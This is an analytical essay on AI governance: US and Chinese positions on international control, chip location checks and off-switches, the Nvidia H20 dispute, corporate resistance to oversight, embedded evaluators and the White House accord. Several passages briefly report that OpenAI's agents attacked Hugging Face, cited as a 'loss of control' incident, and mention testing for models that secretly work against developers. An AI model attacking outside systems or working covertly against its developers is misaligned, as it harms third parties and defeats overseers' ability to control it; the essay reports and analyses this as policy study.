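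Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) adds that he was open to working with other countries on specific harms, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. It also quotes the administration's complaint, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On this view, a UN body with power over AI would give America's main rival a say over American laboratories.

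Trump took the same position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to stifle the technology, Daily Sabah reported. But he also said in the speech that AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully.

That admission matters because *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, had linked the American position partly to doubts about large-scale risks. By November 2026 the president had publicly acknowledged dangers, though not necessarily existential ones, and he still ruled out international regulation. Better evidence of danger may therefore not be enough to change the policy, since much of the objection is about who would be in charge. The administration does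 accept some domestic oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the federal government review new models before release.

Xi Jinping sounds more willing to accept limits. On 17 July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems should keep AI "always under human control". According to the official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he also called for a global framework based on consensus and opposed any attempt to put one country's security above that of others.

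Chinese officials can keep Chinese AI under human control without international control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, the China specialist Rebecca Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She adds that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to the specific risk of losing control of AI. His concern may be sincere, but it does not commit him to accepting foreign inspectors.

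China has mostly offered help so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. This help may make recipients more dependent on China, but it gives foreigners no authority over Chinese laboratories.

China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists its functions, which include matching suppliers of AI with users, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of them involves inspecting a laboratory, approving a training run or shutting down a model. WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat, it deals only with civilian AI, and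 members can leave on a year's notice.

China gives up a little control through the voting rules. If the Council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so on paper the other members could outvote China. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day adopt binding rules. China could then be bound by a rule it had opposed, although it could still leave, and WAICO has no inspectors to check whether it complies.

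Beijing also gives up little by preferring consensus at the UN, because a state that must agree to a rule can block it. CSIS thinks UN governance appeals to China as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. China might accept more outside control if the United States offered to be bound by the same rules, but the United States has not made that offer, so this is untested. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither this agreement nor the channel for reporting AI incidents that they had agreed to create in September gives either side any power over the other's laboratories.

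Countries with less AI of their own tend to ask for more international control, partly because decisions made in other countries already affect them and they want a say in the rules. At the Security Council debate in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to restrain the few countries and companies with "immense power over the rest of the world". Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Russia also wanted the UN to have a role, but its delegate complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Security Council and asked who would decide what counted as responsible use.

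### Sovereign AI and the fear of being cut off

Sovereign AI is the usual name for attempts to escape this dependence. Governments once took digital sovereignty to mean mainly keeping data inside the country. Kishore Balaji, an IBM executive quoted by Asianet Newsable (2026), says the discussion now includes who operates a system, who holds its encryption keys and where its models run. Control over each of these protects a country against a different risk.

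| What the country wants to control | What a foreign supplier might do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Data | Copy or analyse sensitive records |
| Encryption keys | Read stored records, or refuse to unlock them |
| Operation | Watch how people use the system, slow it down or give others priority |
| Model | Withdraw it, or change its answers in an update |
| Hardware | Refuse repairs and replacements, or disable it remotely |

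Suppose a health ministry stores its records in its own capital, in a data centre run by a foreign cloud company. If the company holds the encryption keys, it can read the records, and its home government may be able to order it to hand them over. The ministry can prevent this by keeping the keys itself. But an AI model normally works on unencrypted text, so whoever runs the machines may still see the patient files that doctors send to the model. If the company owns the model, it can also withdraw the model no matter who holds the keys.

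In mid-2026, the fear of losing access to foreign AI gained a concrete example when Washington ordered foreigners cut off from Anthropic's models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5 to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, on 2 June. The order came ten days later. The US Department of Commerce lifted it on 1 July, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say its stated reason had proved overstated. The model can find weaknesses in software, which helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them, so an organisation that loses access is worse off against anybody who keeps it.

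The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the Europeans had used the model for only ten days, so they had little time to become dependent on it. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a supplier's government can act, even against its allies, than of the damage a cut-off would do. The damage would probably be greater after several years, once hospitals and power companies had built their routines around a model. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an Anthropic executive, told a summit in New Delhi in December 2026 that people are more likely to rely on a model if they trust that nobody will turn off their access. Anthropic can promise this only for itself, not for the US government.

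A buyer can also face new restrictions on machines it already owns. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule about remote access, which mostly means renting computing power from somebody else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world needs American permission to use covered chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit is roughly the computing power of 760 H200 chips, going by Nvidia's published speeds. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, so a company in Brazil that bought them for local customers might need Washington's permission before renting them to a Chinese company.

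Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they could not import. But for the chips' owner, the terms changed after the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. It also questions whether existing law gives the department authority to restrict remote access. At the UN, Kratsios had promised to help allies build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. A country that accepts gains data centres on its own soil, but American rules can still limit how it uses them.

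Refusing foreign AI is also risky. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have AI talent and resources but can't compete alone. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, restrict the service, hold back the best models or impose worse terms of trade. If they limit their use of these systems, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The dilemma assumes that no bridge power can afford to build its own frontier models, which the paper's figures make plausible. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. They project that the hardware for the leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028.

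A country could escape part of the dilemma by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its weights, and running it on its own machines. The developer could not take it back. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences may restrict its use, as Meta's did by prohibiting most military uses of its Llama models. A government in an emergency could probably ignore a licence. It could do less about their second objection, that frontier states may stop the release of future models once they consider them dangerous. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its own open models. A country that relies on downloaded models could therefore still fall behind later, even though it would keep the models it has.

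Abecassis and colleagues would rather have the bridge powers build frontier models together. Each member would get guaranteed access and a share in decisions, in return for giving up some independence to its partners. If governments joined, it would suggest that they can accept shared control when they have a vote and guaranteed access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey support the idea but admit its limits. The partnership would not make chips, so even if it succeeded, it would probably run on chips designed in the United States. Europe also has about a tenth of the operating AI compute of the United States, and nobody has shown that the newest methods for training one model across many sites work at the largest scale.

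### How a chip could report its location or stop working

Governments hoping to use chips for verification usually start with location, because a location check needs little information. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A server sends a message to a chip, and the chip answers with proof of its identity. The server uses the response time to estimate how far away the chip is.

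The chip proves its identity through remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip at the factory. When a server sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with this key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A smuggler can't replay an old answer because the number is different each time. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the basic software it is running, so the server can check whether somebody has altered that software.

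The distance estimate depends on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. An answer that returns after 10 milliseconds therefore came from at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal over fibre needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

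A manufacturer could build an off-switch into a chip by designing it to obey a signed command to stop. The owner could defeat this fairly easily by disconnecting the chip from outside networks, so that the command never arrived. An expiring licence would be harder to defeat. The chip would work only for a limited time, perhaps a month, unless it received a new signed permission, so the overseer could shut it down by not renewing the permission. Disconnecting the chip would not help the owner, because it would also block the renewal.

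The location check and the expiring licence share some parts, including a secret key, protected software and a way for the chip to prove its identity. This makes it hard for a buyer to tell a limited safety control from a backdoor. The buyer can see that the chip reports its location but cannot easily confirm that it does nothing else. An advanced processor has tens of billions of transistors, and the manufacturer keeps most of the design secret. If a 128-bit secret code unlocked a hidden command, a tester trying a trillion codes a second would need, on average, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe to find it. The manufacturer can also add functions through software updates after the buyer has finished testing.

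Even when a device does exactly what its seller says, two governments may disagree about what to call it. The United States may regard a switch that disables smuggled chips as a safety control, but a Chinese ministry that depends on those chips has good reason to call it a backdoor, particularly if only Americans hold the key.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The dispute over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, began with American efforts to stop smuggling. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to locate exported chips. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks. Trump had banned H20 sales to China earlier that year but allowed them again.

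On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as citing American lawmakers' demands for location tracking and claiming that American experts had revealed "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" in Nvidia's chips. The regulator based its accusation on these American statements, not on a fault that its own engineers had found in an H20. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

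Despite the denial, Beijing in effect blocked sales of the H20 from around August, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it was preparing software that could estimate which country a chip was in and help data-centre operators monitor their chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* describes the software as an optional update that customers would install themselves. That same week, Trump said he would let China buy the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

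China was reluctant to accept this chip as well. In January 2026, the Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted* reported that officials had told companies not to buy it unless necessary. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, worth over $54 billion at about $27,000 each. But in July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company could reportedly have up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that China was ordering few of them.

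Beijing may have used security as a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers. One way to tell is to look at whom it restricts and what leads it to ease the restrictions. A government worried about backdoors should be strictest with its army and ministries, and should ease restrictions if it can examine the chips or isolate them. If it mainly wants to protect its own industry, it should restrict private buyers too, and ease restrictions when domestic factories can't meet demand. If it wants a bargaining chip, its policy should change around diplomatic meetings.

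China's conduct fits each of these explanations to some extent. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) cites a report that Beijing planned to let private companies buy the H200 while barring the military, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure on security grounds. Officials also reportedly considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips, which would not protect against a backdoor in an American one. Some analysts quoted in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* thought Beijing wanted leverage before a visit by Trump. Protection of domestic industry best explains the treatment of private companies, while fear of foreign control is a good reason for the ban on state bodies. The American bills made the accusation easier to believe, whether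 or not Beijing believed it.

Washington moved further towards controls on chips during 2026. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In November the Senate was considering whether to attach the Act to the annual defence bill.

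Infobae notes that under the Act, the government would learn where a diverted chip was but could not disable it. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or chips that report their position. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Depending on how often processors had to verify it, this could work much like the expiring licence described above.

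On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that more than 100,000 processors are already covered. The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial, because the company requires the software openly and has announced no ability to shut anything down with it. Still, a feature that Nvidia called optional in December 2025 was compulsory for some foreign customers within a year. A Chinese official who had predicted in 2025 that location tracking would lead to tighter control could cite the software and Foster's plan as support.

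### The Clipper chip and Crypto AG

Governments have tried both open and secret controls on encryption equipment, and both give foreign buyers reason to be cautious. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decode them. Two US government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover a chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The government announced this arrangement but kept the encryption method secret.

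Few people wanted to buy a telephone whose encryption keys were held by the US government, and foreign customers had even less reason to. The control also had a technical weakness. Each call included a data field that allowed investigators to identify the phone's Clipper chip, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from forging this field. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then make encrypted calls that the investigators' keys would not open. The government had largely given up on Clipper by 1996.

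Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries during the twentieth century. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had it sell machines whose codes they could break, and for decades they read the messages of friendly and hostile governments. Most of the company's employees did not know, so an engineer could have told a customer in good faith that the machines had no backdoor.

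The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had links to the West. Their suspicion protected them, though an outsider could easily have called it paranoid. This is a strong reason not to dismiss China's questions about the H20, although it is not evidence either way about whether that chip has a backdoor. Both precedents also involve eavesdropping, which is most useful when the victim never notices. Shutting down a country's chips on a large scale would reveal the control on first use and probably end the seller's business there.

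### What it would take to trust a control

Some engineers believe a seller can add a location check to a chip without weakening its security. Software experts have said this of Nvidia's products, according to Republic World. A foreign buyer would still want a way to confirm this. The usual suggestions are open designs, joint manufacture and mutual inspection.

With an open design, the manufacturer would publish the circuits and software that perform the control. The buyer's experts could look for hidden functions and compile the software themselves to confirm that it matched the version on the chip. They would then need to check that the factory had followed the published design by taking randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer, which destroys them, and comparing the layers with the plans under a microscope.

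Suppose a country buys 100,000 H200 chips for $2.7 billion and somebody has altered 1 per cent of them. If the country examined 300 chips at random, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Examining the chips destroys them, so this would cost about $8 million, or 0.3 per cent of the order. If only ten chips had been altered, the country would need to destroy about 26,000 for the same chance, which would cost around $700 million. Sampling therefore works much better against a hidden off-switch, which would have to be in many chips to do serious harm, than against a spying device, which might need to be in only one.

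These figures assume that inspectors recognise alterations when they see them. Some are very hard to spot, because an engineer can change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in its silicon without changing its shape. A hidden function could also sit in the main processor rather than the control, so publishing only the control's design would not be enough. Nvidia would have to show foreign governments much of the design that gives it its commercial lead, and do so again for each new generation of chips.

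Making the control jointly would avoid some of this exposure. The two sides could put it on a small separate chip, simple enough for a factory with older equipment to make. Engineers from both countries could watch its production, or each country could make one of two chips that worked only together. The seller would need to design the main processor so that it couldn't run without the small chip, and the buyer would still have to trust that the processor contained no switch of its own.

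Mutual inspection would give both governments a reason to keep the control free of hidden weaknesses. If American and Chinese data centres used the same device under the same rules, a weakness would endanger Americans too. Trade in these chips currently runs mostly from the United States to China, so the United States could put a control into China's machines without accepting an equivalent one in its own. To make the arrangement mutual, the United States would have to allow a device that Chinese engineers had helped to build into its data centres, which is unlikely for now because it rejects outside control.

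None of these methods would solve the commitment problem, because the holder of a known off-switch could still misuse it. A buyer might limit the harm by using the chips only where it could tolerate losing them. China's reported rule of January 2026 roughly followed this approach. It would have kept the H200 out of ministries but let private companies buy it.

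## Why companies refuse outside control of their models

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so an overseer would need their cooperation even if every government agreed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that publicly funded universities began the research behind systems like ChatGPT. By 2022, however, companies were responsible for all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's AI Index.

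Companies have four main reasons to refuse outsiders access to their models: trade secrets, revenue and speed, legal liability, and control over how customers use the models. Each reason leads them to resist a different demand on the scale from sharing information, to accepting a veto, to letting outsiders operate the systems, to giving them an off-switch.

### What companies want to protect

Companies resist giving up information to protect their trade secrets. A rival that learned how a company designed and trained its model could skip months of failed experiments. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives this as an example of how closed models make public oversight harder.

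Companies are more willing to share secrets with a few people they trust. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined several developers in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the text a model produces while working through a problem. The developers then decided which non-public information METR could publish.

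Companies resist an outside veto because they want to protect their revenue and speed. A company earns nothing from a finished model while it waits for permission to release it, and its rivals keep working. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a three-month approval process that applied only to American companies would use up half their lead. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees complained, months before the attack on Hugging Face, about poor monitoring of new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. An outsider with a veto could have held up that schedule.

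Fear of lawsuits can make a company resist outside inspection, because an evaluator's written warning could later serve as evidence that the company knew about a danger. This is a practical worry for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The same fear can sometimes make a company want a licence, because it could use a public authority's approval of a model to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

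A company's control over how its model is used matters most when an outsider wants to operate the model or be able to switch it off. AI companies can already cut off their customers. Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models* describes how Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025 for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to run safety tests and compare the models' performance. An overseer able to switch off a model could cut off customers the company wanted to serve, and one that operated the model could also serve customers the company had turned away.

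### A game between two companies

Even a company that would like everyone to accept oversight may refuse to go first. The table below shows two companies, A and B, each deciding whether to accept an overseer. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
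| **A refuses** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If company B accepts outside control, company A gets 10 by refusing, because it can move faster and win B's customers, and 8 by accepting. If B refuses, A gets 5 by refusing and only 2 by accepting. A therefore does better by refusing in either case, and B can reason the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies refuse and get 5, although both would prefer the 8 they could get by accepting together.

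A government could change the result by imposing a penalty of 4 on any company that refuses.

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| **A refuses** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 |

Accepting is now better whatever the other company does (8 to 6 if the other accepts, 2 to 1 if it refuses). The penalty has to be larger than 3 to have this effect. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each company would want to do whatever the other did, so the result would depend on whether they trusted each other to accept. With a penalty below 2, both would still refuse and would incur the penalty.

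Now suppose B is a foreign company that the penalty cannot reach.

| | Foreign B accepts | Foreign B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A refuses** | 6, 2 | 1, 5 |

B refuses, because it gets 10 instead of 8 if A accepts and 5 instead of 2 if A refuses. A still accepts, since 2 is better than 1. The law has made A comply, but A's payoff has fallen from 5 to 2, while the payoff of B, its foreign rival, has risen from 5 to 10. A would have a strong reason to lobby against the law. It would also pay up to 3 to move its work out of the government's reach if it could then refuse again without a penalty.

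Singh and Reuel suggest that threatening to relocate may be enough to deter strict oversight, and *Silicon Sovereigns* finds that most states outside the European Union have avoided new AI laws partly for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. A government can sometimes get around this problem by denying the foreign company something it needs, such as customers or chips. In this example, A accepts no matter what B does, so B would accept too if it valued what it stood to lose at more than 2.

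Companies might also cooperate without a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both accept oversight until one refuses, after which both refuse forever. The first to refuse gets 10 in that round and 5 in every later one, instead of 8 in each. Continuing to accept oversight is better for a company if it values the next round more than 0.4 times as much as the present one. But this works only if each company can quickly see what the other is doing, and it fails if a company expects its next model to put it so far ahead that later rounds won't matter.

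A company that fears AI may still refuse outside control if its rivals refuse it too. Suppose two companies consider an unsupervised race so dangerous that mutual refusal is worth only 3 to each of them. If accepting control alone is worth 2, each company still does better by refusing when the other refuses. So a company can sincerely say that AI is dangerous and still refuse to be restrained alone. Its response to a rule that would also bind its rivals is better evidence of its motives.

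### Meta's refusal and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. The Act puts legal duties on companies that develop these models, and the voluntary code gives them a way to show that they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

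The game explains Meta's choice better than the other companies' choices. If refusing were as profitable as in the first table, all of them should have refused. But the Act applied, and the European Commission could enforce it, whether or not they signed. A company that refused therefore gave up a convenient way to prove compliance and still had to comply with all of the Act.

Meta's stated reason for not signing the code is liability, since a regulator might later hold a company to the code's detailed promises. If that were its only concern, Meta should be willing to sign a clearer and narrower text, while a wish for less oversight should also lead it to oppose the duties in the Act itself. Kaplan complained in the same statement that Europe was taking the wrong path on AI, which suggests that Meta objected to more than the drafting.

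Anthropic's experience is closer to the case in which one company accepts a limit alone. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

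The exception for a company with a large lead makes sense in the game, because such a company can pause and still be in front. If its lead raised the value of accepting alone from 2 to 6, it would do better to accept even when its rival refused, since refusing is worth only 5. Without such a lead, the original payoffs apply. The change supports the view that promises made alone are fragile, although one would also expect it from a company that had simply become less cautious.

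The new policy relied more on publishing reports about the risks of Anthropic's models. The company had weakened a veto it held over itself and offered outsiders more information instead. Its next offer, in September, took the same approach.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and publish what they find about its risks. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

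In the simple version of the game, neither company would have volunteered. One explanation is that evaluators ask for much less than an overseer with a veto would. They receive information under a contract, and the company can keep training while they read it. The companies also had more reason to agree than before, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and both companies needed to reassure politicians and customers.

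In the negotiations that followed, the companies tried to protect their trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published on 5 October. It says they feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

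Secrecy is a difficulty because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a laboratory might discover a cheaper training method that also makes its models more likely to hide their mistakes. Describing the method in a report would reveal it to competitors, but without that description readers might not be able to judge how serious the danger was.

A company worried only about leaks should be satisfied by measures that prevent them, such as secure rooms and limits on whom evaluators can work for next. If it also demands a say over their conclusions, it probably wants to protect its reputation as well. By this test Anthropic's position improved within days. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports these terms:

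- Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models, meaning their internal design, are off limits.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they hide.

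Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from some independent evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

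Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not simply publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose the evaluator METR and could end the arrangement.

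OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, and two other AI research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing a "cool off" period. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

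Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that it chooses which employees the group can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo published these terms itself. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to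 employees it had not already approved.

One of the critics, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more generous. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but agrees that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

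Access alone won't make these evaluations useful. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo Research published before its agreement with OpenAI, warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if their findings did not affect decisions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside researchers had only six days on site, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report, although the researchers said its main conclusions stayed the same.

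The reported terms at both companies cover what evaluators may see and publish but don't let them stop a training run or a release, so the companies still make those decisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, in which each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

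1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. It will empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work.
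4. It will appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee this work and make sure that problems are fixed.

The internal team and the outside auditors both send their reports to the board committee. Görgen points out that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

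Reporting to directors could still help, because directors can dismiss a chief executive, and if they ignored a written warning, they might have to explain themselves in court after an accident. But they also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late. The public and the government that signed the accord might never learn what the auditors found.

The accord has no penalty, so it would have to rely on each company accepting as long as the others do. The reports go to each company's own board, which weakens this arrangement because rivals cannot easily see whether the others are keeping their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked their evaluators to the accord, but a company could meet its terms with an auditor whose findings stayed inside the company.

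By early December the signatories had produced mostly a timetable. The White House announced the dates after a meeting on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for their board committees to meet and review compliance by that January date too. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let evaluators in.

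### A government that rejected a company's limits

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense refused to accept limits that Anthropic had placed on Claude, the AI model it supplied to the department. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

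Anthropic would not drop the two limits. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. That spring, courts disagreed about whether to suspend the measures while the case continued. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the ban, and said it contained similar limits.

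The department's position resembles that of a country that wants sovereign AI. If an army needs a private supplier's permission, the supplier may object to an operation during a crisis. The department's supporters could add that elected officials and courts, rather than an unelected company, should decide what the military may do. Anthropic's main replies were that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can also buy elsewhere, as the department did.

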